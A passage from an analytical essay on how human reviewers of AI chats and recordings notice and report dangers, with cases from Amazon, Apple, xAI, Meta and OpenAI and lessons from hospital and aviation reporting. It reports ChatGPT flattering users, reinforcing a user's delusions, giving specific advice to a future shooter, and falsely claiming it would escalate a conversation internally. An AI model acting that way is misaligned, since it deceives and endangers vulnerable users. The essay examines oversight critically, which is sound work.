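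The courts may establish who knew what. Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, accusing the companies behind Grok of misleading consumers about its safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). A spokesperson replied that users had worked hard to get around the safeguards and that the company had acted promptly to tighten them. New Mexico sued on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Its complaint alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, and that managers dismissed or ignored the warnings (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*).

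No court has tested these claims, and the complaint doesn't single out tutors among the employees. If the claims are true, the warnings failed mainly because people with the authority to act on them chose not to. Outsourcing and narrow tasks were not the main problem, since the tutors worked for xAI itself and the safety staff at X had the job of looking for this kind of harm.

### Meta's chat raters and the smart glasses

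Reviewers of Meta AI's chats sometimes know whose conversation they are reading. The contractors in Smith's 2025 article could see Facebook users sharing private information with the chatbot. This was bad for the users' privacy, but a rater who read a threat might have been able to report it with the user's name, which OpenAI's and Google's raters usually can't do. The contractors complained about how much they could see, but it is unclear from their complaint whether any of them had ever tried to report a user who seemed dangerous.

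Workers in Nairobi labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses for the vendor Sama, helping to train the AI in the glasses. One told two Swedish newspapers, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies" (Fortune, 2026). Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) quotes another, who said of the people filmed undressing or using the toilet, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

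That worker had noticed a possible violation of someone's privacy and made a sensible judgement about it. The journalists he told said he was nervous because he could lose everything if his employer found out he had met them.

The newspapers published their investigation in late February 2026, after interviewing more than 30 Sama employees, some of whom worked on other projects. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web reports that 1,108 workers received six days' notice.

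The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show what kind. Meta might have wanted to punish the workers for talking, or decided that it could no longer trust a vendor whose staff described users' private videos to journalists, or had other complaints about Sama. The motive may hardly matter to a reviewer at another vendor. At most a few dozen of the 1,108 can have spoken to the newspapers, so nearly everyone who lost their work had said nothing. A reviewer who is willing to risk her own job may be much less willing to speak if a thousand colleagues could lose theirs too.

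The workers' decision to talk to journalists led regulators in Britain and Kenya to open investigations, and a class action followed. But a company shouldn't want its reviewers to depend on the press. Journalists may also take months to publish, which is too slow for an emergency, and they can't look up a user's account.

### Where the reports stopped

| Case | Assigned task | What reviewers met | Available route | Where it failed |
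|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, 2019 | Transcribe and annotate speech | A suspected sexual assault | Asking for guidance; Amazon said it had procedures | Action: the answer was not to interfere |
| Google Assistant, 2019 | Transcribe speech | A woman in distress | No clear guidelines | Deciding or reporting |
| Siri, 2019 | Grade activations and responses | Apparent drug deals | None for sensitive content | Reporting |
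| Kenosha Guard, 2020 | Apply Facebook's rules | A call to arms and death threats | A specialist team | Noticing or deciding |
| Grok, 2025 | Label the chatbot's output | Requests for sexual images of children | An internal flag, later also managers | Possibly action |
| Meta's glasses, 2026 | Label video | People who seemed unaware of the camera | None known | Unclear |

Kenosha is the only case that may have failed because reviewers didn't notice something. From the experiments, we would expect such failures to be common. Two thirds of the radiologists in Williams's first study missed a large breast mass, and tired transcribers are unlikely to be so much more observant. A likelier explanation is that people who miss something have nothing to report, as in the fieldwork interviews.

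The failures to act are also less certain than the failures to report. A worker knows whether her screen has a button for alarming material, but she may not know what happens after she presses it. If Amazon had passed the suspected assault to the police, the transcribers might never have found out, and they could have told Bloomberg in good faith that the company did nothing.

Direct employment evidently didn't guarantee a useful response, since the tutors worked for xAI and the Romanian transcribers apparently worked for Amazon. It may still have helped in ways these cases can't show. For instance, the tutors' managers also worked for xAI, so when the company decided that tutors should report illegal material to them, it could simply tell the tutors to do so.

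### Why working reports stay out of the news

A reviewer whose report leads to an arrest has little reason to risk her job by telling the press. Her company is unlikely to publicise the case, because doing so would mean admitting that people read users' conversations. But a reviewer who had nowhere to send a report has more reason to go to the press, because she has a grievance and a newsworthy story. The cases in the press are therefore a very unrepresentative sample, even if they are all accurate.

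A simple model shows how large the distortion could be. Let f be the share of reviewers' concerns that come to nothing, and suppose that such a concern is k times as likely to reach the press as one that leads to action. The share of failures among the cases in the press is then

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If k is 50 and only one concern in ten comes to nothing, failures will still make up 85% of the press cases. If half of all concerns come to nothing, the figure is 98%. Six press cases would all be failures about 89% of the time at the worse rate and 37% of the time at the better one. Seeing six failures should therefore raise the odds of the worse rate over the better one by a factor of only about 2.4, and by less if the cases influenced each other. The three stories about voice assistants probably did, because they appeared within four months and each made editors more interested in the next.

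By April 2026, xAI had sent more than 260,000 reports to NCMEC. Even if only one in a thousand had begun with a tutor, more than 260 tutor flags would have reached the authorities. None of the tutors in the press accounts describes such a case. There may have been none, but a tutor who flags an item and moves on to the next would seldom hear that it had led to anything.

Missed problems come to light only when someone else has seen them too. In Kenosha, hundreds of users had reported the event, a shooting followed, and an employee leaked the internal figures. Few people besides a reviewer see a private chat with a chatbot. If a rater overlooks the threat against the former wife and the man does nothing, nobody will know it was missed. If he attacks her, the police may find the chat on his phone, but they would have no reason to ask whether a rater had scored it for friendliness.

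Because of how these cases were selected, they are more reliable as evidence of companies' procedures than of how often such cases occur. One truthful worker is enough to establish that a form had no place for an emergency, if her colleagues used the same form. The journalists in 2019 were looking for invasions of privacy rather than for companies without reporting procedures, yet reviewers for Amazon, Google and Apple all complained of missing or unhelpful guidance. This makes it less likely that the journalists simply found the employers with the worst procedures. However, workers who have a good channel inside the company may be less inclined to talk to journalists about anything.

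The companies could use records they already hold to estimate how often reviewers report serious cases. They would count every concern reviewers raised, including those that led to action, and then have someone reread a random sample of the items reviewers had not flagged. Suppose reviewers raised concerns about 200 serious cases in a million conversations, and a second reading of 20,000 of the others found 16 more. That would imply about 800 missed cases in the million, so reviewers would have reported roughly one in five. With only 16 cases in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to one in three.

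## ChatGPT conversations reviewed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could probably make such an estimate for ChatGPT from its own files. It hasn't published one, but blog posts, leaked instructions and lawsuits show how its staff and contractors dealt with several problems between spring 2025 and autumn 2026. In some of these cases people noticed the problem and told someone, so the cases help show whether a wider remit would have been enough.

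### Testers who felt something was off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

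OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests measured its personality and its skill at mathematics, coding and chat. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced model designers talked to the new version to form an impression of it, which the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried it, and OpenAI looked at how they used it and how often they gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

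The automated tests and the user trial went well, but some designers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. No test in the release process measured it either. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet made their work part of that process.

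OpenAI released an update that had scored well, despite a few experts' unease. It did so mainly because users in the trial had liked the update, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

These testers had a much wider remit than raters do. They worked for OpenAI, used their own judgement, and could report a feeling they couldn't fully explain. Their observations reached the decision-makers, who gave more weight to the numbers. A vague report is easy to set aside, and a tester with "sycophancy" on a checklist might have written a much more specific one. Checklists may therefore help people describe problems as well as notice them.

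A calculation with invented numbers suggests that the testers' unease deserved more weight. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault that no test measures, and that testers complain about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After a complaint, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

Good scores on tests that can't detect the fault should not lower this figure. The user trial might even raise it, because people tend to like being agreed with. If 90% of updates with this fault do well in such a trial, compared with 60% of sound ones, the chance that the update has the fault rises to about 19%. Delaying the update by a week to look into a risk that large would have done OpenAI very little harm.

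Another weakness of the user trial was that OpenAI relied on users' approval to decide whether the training had worked, after training the model partly on that approval. During training, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies like those with high scores. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

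Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the scores look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The second promise matters more for faults that nobody has thought of yet, but it is harder to keep because managers would have to delay a popular product because of someone's hunch.

### Distress that nobody was searching for

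In the same months, some users were losing touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reproduces a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI did not see how widespread these conversations were. The company's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

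Allan Brooks was one of these users. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of his conversations with ChatGPT from around May 2025. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. Like the invented woman who thinks her neighbours are sending her messages through the television, he hadn't broken any rules.

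Limited scope is a better explanation here than it was for the GPT-4o update, but the limit was in which conversations OpenAI's software selected for review. An investigator looking for fraud would probably never have opened Brooks's conversations, so adding a box for delusions to the investigator's form would have made no difference unless OpenAI had first changed what the software selected. A rater reading a random sample of ordinary chats had a better, though still small, chance of coming across someone like Brooks.

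Software that could have identified Brooks may already have existed. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to him. This is evidence of what the tools can detect, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI received a flag during the conversations. If the investigators weren't looking for distress, it may have been nobody's job to read one.

Brooks eventually realised what had happened and tried to report it himself. ChatGPT falsely told him that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that his distress automatically triggered an internal flag. This was worse than having no reporting channel, because a user who believes such a reply may stop looking for a real channel.

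Other users did reach OpenAI's executives, who in March 2025 were receiving emails about strange, revelatory conversations with the chatbot, according to MIT Media Lab's *what openai did when chatgpt users lost touch with reality*, an extract from the same New York Times article. That month the lab and OpenAI published troubling findings about heavy users. OpenAI's safety researchers thought of helping these users by suggesting a break during marathon sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The company didn't adopt the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

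Those researchers worked on safety, had data on the exact problem and could talk to colleagues about it, yet they still hesitated. Their doubt about how hard to push seems a little like that of the annotators in Buenos Aires, who tried to guess what the client would value. The objection to the study may have been fair, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and harmless, so it needed much weaker evidence than withdrawing the model, for example.

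By August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks in very long sessions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) also describes a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

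The reviewers' role has since widened. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification when software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It was also about to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a similar message. These options give reviewers a less drastic way to respond to a person in danger than calling the police.

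They still wouldn't do much for the woman with the television. She is an adult, she threatens nobody, and someone who is afraid of her neighbours may not have chosen a trusted contact. Better replies from the chatbot would probably help her more than a report. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. It acknowledged that ChatGPT might fail to detect the danger and said it was working on an update to bring such users back to reality. Such an update reaches everyone in the same state, including users whose conversations no human reads.

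### A ban in June and a shooting in February

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company.

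The authorities say that eight months later the same person, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the June decision in a letter to the Canadian government two weeks after the shooting became national news. She wrote that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for a referral. OpenAI had since asked mental health, behavioural and police experts to help refine the threshold. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone planning violence never mentions the target, means or timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under these criteria if it found it today.

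The earlier steps in the process had almost all worked. The software selected the conversation, and a reviewer whose job was to look for this kind of danger read it. The reviewers took it seriously enough for the company to ban the user. A longer list of things to look for would not have helped, because gun violence was already on it.

The rule about what to do next was narrower than the rest. Reviewers could conclude that a user was dangerous enough to ban but not dangerous enough to warrant a phone call. A ban alone is an odd response to that conclusion, because it tells the user that somebody has noticed and stops the company from seeing what she writes unless she returns under another name. This user did return. OpenAI has software to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it found her second account only after the authorities had released her name.

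The second account went unnoticed, so the case contains two different problems. Wider criteria in June might have brought in the police, and better detection would have brought the later conversations to a reviewer. A rater might have found one of those conversations by chance, but nobody could rely on that.

OpenAI also seems to have missed a chance to review old cases between the two events. O'Leary dated the work with the experts to "several months" before her letter, so the company had probably begun to relax its criteria before the shooting. She mentioned no attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rereading those cases would have taken time that a small team may not have had, but they were probably the most promising ones to reread, because reviewers had already judged the users dangerous enough to ban.

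The reviewers' questions in June were about the user, but ChatGPT's replies may have mattered too. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) recounts a Mother Jones investigation that found the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. As the title indicates, ChatGPT also gave specific advice. If any of that advice was in the conversations that reviewers read in June, closing the account stopped one user from getting more of it, but the model could have given the same advice to others who asked. In that case, somebody also had to report the replies to the people who train the model.

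### Who decided not to call the police

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school during the shooting filed 30 more complaints, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team concluded in June 2025 that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police.

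In the September complaints, the plaintiffs add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and public policy, overruled this recommendation. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads the team. The plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone who reports to him made the decision and that Altman approved it. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand.

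Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that politics and public relations play no part in their decisions. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

No court has decided who is right, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. O'Leary's letter would still be accurate even if the investigators had judged the threat credible and someone else had decided it wasn't imminent. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon denies Lehane's role and any political motive but doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. The dispute over Lehane matters a great deal to how much blame the company deserves, but much less to the question of what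 reviewers report.

In both the plaintiffs' account and OpenAI's, trained staff noticed the danger. The plaintiffs say the staff reported it and people above them chose not to act, while in OpenAI's account the staff applied a threshold that turned out to be too high. Nobody in either account kept quiet because the problem was outside their task. Low pay and outsourcing don't explain the decision either, since the investigators worked directly for OpenAI. Tumbler Ridge is therefore the clearest counterexample to the idea that dangerous conversations lead to no action mainly because reviewers' tasks are too narrow.

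This is still only one case, and lawsuits are as unrepresentative as press reports. Lawyers can find records of a warning that was overruled, but when a rater skims past a threat, the only record is a score for style.

The chain of command also matters for future cases because an investigator who sees a recommendation fail may expect less of the next one, like the reviewer in the threshold example. Kwon said that investigators come to work knowing that they may have to make a decision they will "think about for the rest of their lives". People who feel that way won't easily stop speaking up, but they may start to make only the recommendations they expect to succeed.

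Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, because the only people examining their safety systems are the people who make money from them. A legal duty to report violent threats would give the company less discretion over whether to report them.

Reports of child exploitation give some idea of how much a legal duty can increase reporting. Child exploitation was one of the few things OpenAI's investigators were looking for in early 2025, and the company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about it in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI refers a little over two cases of possible violence a day to the police. Much of the gap must have other causes, since software can match known images far more reliably than it can judge whether a person means what they type.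 A legal duty can also produce many doubtful reports, as it does for the banks in Takáts's model.

### What a lower threshold costs

Relaxing the criteria for referring users to the police catches more dangerous people but also exposes more harmless ones, and the number of harmless people referred can grow quickly. Suppose that software flags 10,000 users for violent talk, and 20 of them are planning an attack. Each of the 20 has a 50% chance of mentioning each of three details: a target, a means and a time. The other 9,980, who are writing thrillers or venting, each have a 10% chance of mentioning each detail. The company could refer everyone who mentions all three details, at least two, or at least one.

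| Details needed for a referral | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| At least two | 10 | about 280 |
| At least one | 17 or 18 | about 2,700 |

Requiring two details instead of three finds about four times as many dangerous users and refers 28 times as many harmless ones. All of these figures are invented, and real people who name a target are probably more likely to name a time too. OpenAI's reviewers also read each conversation in context, so they should do much better than a rule that counts details. Better judgement can reduce the trade-off between missing dangerous users and referring harmless ones, but it can't eliminate it while attackers are this rare.

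OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. It also did not disclose how many referrals led to an arrest or how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless.

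As evidence, OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases, one involving cyberstalking in Florida and the other a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The farmer was accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

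Reporting the man may have saved a child's life, or he may have lost nearly two months of freedom over things he typed but would never have done. The public record isn't enough to tell which. This is normal for prevention, because when no attack happens, it's hard to tell whether someone stopped one.

The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man had written, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious flaw, because a line about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot has just proposed a crime story or has spent an hour agreeing with everything the user says. A reviewer inside OpenAI can see both sides of the conversation, and investigators and judges need to see them too.

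A man who writes that he will go to his former wife's house and make her sorry would be a difficult case under the new criteria. He names a target and hints at a time (if she ignores this message too), but he gives no means. Under a strict rule he might keep his account and face no further action, whereas the flexible rule would let a reviewer refer him to the police if she or an expert judged the risk to be imminent. He may be bitter but have no intention of acting. The police already deal with such reports from neighbours and relatives, who, unlike the reviewer, know the person they are reporting.

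OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Each report will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to any particular figures. Readers would learn little from the number of referrals alone. It would be more useful to know how often investigators recommended a referral and someone else declined it, since that is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about. The company could publish that number without revealing anything about any user.

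### Project Lily and its escalation instruction

In Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for the rating work, contractors review ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They check whether ChatGPT has answered the prompt, and look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and stock "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK. They must also object when the chatbot acts human. It may say that it has found some information, but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef" or claim to know what an experience is like. The contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy.

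The raters' list therefore now includes sycophancy, which no test in the release process covered in April 2025. If a rater saw ChatGPT tell a man like Brooks that he couldn't die, her task would give her a reason to mark the reply down. A remit usually grows when a problem causes public embarrassment and someone adds it to the form, which works well for problems that recur.

The raters are told to escalate potential safety concerns, and Cox found that this instruction also covers personal information. They can therefore pass on some problems that aren't on the form. A rater who read the threat against the former wife would have permission to act on it, which the transcribers of Alexa and Siri recordings apparently lacked.

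There is no published account of who then receives these tasks, how soon anyone reads them, or whether they reach the investigators. The project is separate from the teams that look for threats. The two could still be linked, but nobody has described a link.

The wording doesn't make clear what escalation is for. An escalated task might go to someone who can help, or it might only be removed from the rating queue to keep unsuitable material out of the training data. The wording mentions safety concerns together with personal information, which slightly suggests the second purpose, because a phone number that the privacy filter missed is a reason to remove an item but not an emergency.

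If the two kinds of task go to the same place, the serious ones could be hard to find, just as they would be among tasks that raters skip for lack of time. A drop-down menu with two reasons would solve this and be easy to add, and OpenAI may already have one.

"Safety concerns" could also mean different things to different raters. Someone who judges replies all day might take it to mean a dangerous reply, but the chatbot's friendly draft to the former wife is safe to read. One person who works on the project complained that the instructions constantly change and often contradict each other. A rater may therefore be unsure whether last month's instruction still applies, and may hesitate to rely on it when it matters.

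Even with a perfect reporting channel, raters would find few dangerous users because they read such a small share of conversations. Suppose 500 raters each rate 150 conversations a week, or 75,000 in total. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026. If each user had only one conversation a week, the raters would read about one in 12,000 conversations. If OpenAI's software missed 1,000 dangerous conversations every week, the raters together would see one about every 12 weeks.

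If ChatGPT reinforced a delusion in only one conversation in 2,000, the raters would see nearly 40 examples a week, enough for someone to notice a pattern within days. The strongest case for listening to raters about things outside their task is therefore that they can notice problems in the model's conduct. They would rarely save an individual from a violent user, but they could have warned OpenAI about the flattery, and perhaps about the delusions, long before the newspapers did. Raters can't see usernames, but they hardly need them to report how the model behaves.

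Constantin notes that the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. This applies even if the recipients can't identify anyone, so removing names doesn't excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the contractors. Users would have even more reason to want to know if a contractor's escalation could lead to a call to the police. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT not to share what the user had written.

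### A team that cannot keep up

The people who read flagged conversations would eventually have to look at anything serious that a rater escalates. The Pulitzer Center article on that team introduces Sarah, who "used to feel like she read people's diaries for a living". According to its title, the team reads the darkest chats too late to help.

Lateness is a different kind of failure from those considered so far. The reviewer notices the problem, judges it serious and reports it to someone willing to act, but by then the user may have done what he said he would do. More staff would help, as would software that puts the most urgent cases first, but giving raters a wider remit could make delays worse.

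Suppose the team can read 7,000 conversations a week and already receives that many. The 500 raters in the last example now start escalating whatever worries them, and they mistakenly escalate 1% of the 75,000 conversations they read each week, which adds 750 to the team's weekly load. After four weeks, 3,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one has to wait about three days if the team reads them in order. By then, the raters have sent the team, on average, perhaps a third of one dangerous conversation that the software had missed. If the software catches a threat that the user means to carry out that night, a three-day wait could mean the team reads it too late.

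Investigators need to see the few conversations in which someone may be about to get hurt, and within hours. A rater's observation that the chatbot keeps agreeing with people who sound ill can wait a few days, and it should go to the people who train the model. OpenAI now also uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for faults, including some that users didn't notice, so raters needn't be the only source of such observations.

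OpenAI's reviewers read the first account's conversations and closed the account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which left ample time for a phone call. Faster review alone would not have changed the outcome.

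## Evidence on proposed fixes

An AI company that wants to learn more from its reviewers can let any reviewer report anything, pay some people to read conversations with an open question in mind, or have software do that reading. It can also slip test cases into the queue or change its contracts with vendors. Hospitals and airlines have decades of experience with some of these ideas. None of these options would have changed OpenAI's first decision about Tumbler Ridge, because the company already knew about the user and chose not to call the police.

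### Hospitals that told staff to report everything

Cross-role flagging lets any reviewer report anything to another team, whatever her own task. American hospitals have long had similar channels for reporting harm to patients. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), measured how well these channels work.

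For an earlier study, doctors had reviewed the records of a random sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance that mainly serves older people. The doctors identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured these events. The hospitals answered for 293 of them, and their systems had captured 40 of those 293 events, or about 14%.

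Hospital staff reported only two of the 18 events that left a patient dead or permanently disabled. Narrow limits on what they were asked to report can't explain this. All 189 hospitals that answered had a general system for reporting harm of any kind, and managers at 34 of them told interviewers that they expected staff to report every instance of harm, and even circumstances that might lead to it. The staff were also not temporary workers on piece rates.

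The managers also suggested why staff hadn't reported the other events. In 62% of all cases, they thought staff hadn't seen the event as something to report, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. In another 25%, staff usually reported that type of event but hadn't this time, and the managers suspected that they had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report it. These are guesses about events two years in the past, but they suggest that when staff didn't report an event, it was usually because they didn't think it was reportable. HHS OIG calculates that the reporting rate would have reached only 38% even if staff had reported every event of the types they usually reported.

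An instruction to report everything may be too vague. None of the 34 hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter problems. Falls are a common subject of hospital safety campaigns. HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events as a teaching aid.

A list of what to report can also limit what people report. Several hospitals in a later inspector general study required reports only when harm led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. An AI company could give its raters a page of examples, such as a threat against a named person or a chatbot that encourages a delusion, and state clearly that other things count too. Some raters would probably still remember the examples and forget the statement, much as the Indian moderators reduced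 long guidelines to a few clear violations.

That later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covered patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of harm events, compared with 86% ten years earlier. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) takes this as a sign of improvement. But the later study counted an event as captured if any surveillance system recorded it, including systems that don't depend on staff reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that record reviews picked up 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients 40%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from people and software that search for harm rather than from staff who volunteer reports.

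Hospitals also made few changes in response to the reports they received. In the first study, they investigated 28 of the 40 events and changed a policy after five. In the second, they investigated 17 of the 48 captured events about which the inspector general had enough information, and made improvements after 11.

Nurses may have more reason than raters to keep quiet, because a report of harm can implicate a colleague or the nurse herself. A rater who reports the man who threatens his former wife accuses nobody at work. But a nurse also has a professional duty to care for her patient and sees him for days, while a rater spends a few minutes on a stranger's text.

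### Two million reports to NASA

Pilots also have good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA still wants to hear about these mistakes, because another crew may make the same one with worse consequences.

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Less than four months later, it agreed to let the space agency NASA receive and process the reports, since people would be more willing to write to an agency that couldn't punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, whether they were involved in a problem or only observed it.

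The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out a procedure that separates the report from the person who wrote it. Reporters put their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy, and they delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

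A pilot can later use the returned strip to prove that she reported a mistake to NASA within ten days. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she has this proof. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation on record in the previous five years. These conditions stop people from using a report to excuse deliberate or repeated rule-breaking.

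NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the system grew from about 400 reports a month in its early days to more than 8,800 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports. Two analysts look at each report within five working days, and reports about the same event go into one record. When a report describes a hazard, the analysts alert an organisation that can fix it. They had sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

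The ASRS can't order anyone to fix anything. But NASA publishes extracts from the reports in a monthly newsletter with more than 33,000 email subscribers, so people can see that somebody reads the reports.

The two million reports show that a confidential channel can attract many reports, but the share of problems that people report is unknown because no one has counted the unreported ones. Some pilots may also report mainly to get back the strip, which helps protect them from punishment for their own mistakes. That protection would help a rater little, since she breaks no rule by reading a threat. She is more likely to worry about lost time, her accuracy score and drawing attention to herself. For her, the equivalent of the strip might be a dated receipt and a promise that the vendor will leave the reported item out of her score. If she lost her place on the project soon afterwards, the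 receipt would at least prove that she had made a report.

The ASRS also exists to make future flights safer, and five working days would be far too slow to protect the man's former wife. NASA makes an exception for reports about crimes and promptly forwards them, with names attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA. An AI company would need a similar exception for reports of urgent danger to a person, but reports about the chatbot's behaviour could take the slower route.

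### What a flagging channel for raters would need

A company that built a channel for reviewers' reports would have to decide who may use it, who receives the reports, whether to pay reviewers for the time they spend writing them, and what to tell reviewers in response.

Hospitals and aviation both offer precedents for opening a reporting channel to every reviewer, including vendors' staff and freelancers. Experience in hospitals suggests that permission to report achieves little by itself, so reviewers would also need examples and some practice. A short exercise with ten conversations, a few of them containing serious problems, would probably teach them more than another page of guidelines.

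The reports should go straight to the AI company, because some are likely to get lost when they pass from one organisation to another. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals captured in the later study, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. They reported five, according to HHS OIG. Some staff had misread the rules. One hospital believed a patient had arrived with an infection, but it had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events is a small sample, but these hospitals had a formal duty to report, and a vendor may have none.

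Paying reviewers for the time they spend reporting removes one obstacle, but it clearly isn't enough by itself, since hospital employees aren't paid by the item and still reported very little. Feedback may matter more in the long run. A reviewer who learns that another team already had the case, or that the company judged an apparent threat to be a song lyric, can make a better decision next time. The company would have to keep its replies brief to protect the user, but even "we acted on this" would show her that the reporting channel works.

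A flagging channel with these features mostly helps reviewers report what they have noticed. Examples and feedback would also help them decide what is worth reporting. The channel does almost nothing for a reviewer who skimmed past the threat, and it can't make the recipients act. OpenAI's instruction to its raters to escalate safety concerns and the internal flag for xAI's tutors are partial versions of this fix. Neither company has published how many reports it received this way or what happened to them.

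### Reading with an open question

A company could assign generalist reviewers to read a sample of conversations and look for anything serious, instead of relying on people who are busy with other work. Hospitals have tested a similar idea, with striking results.

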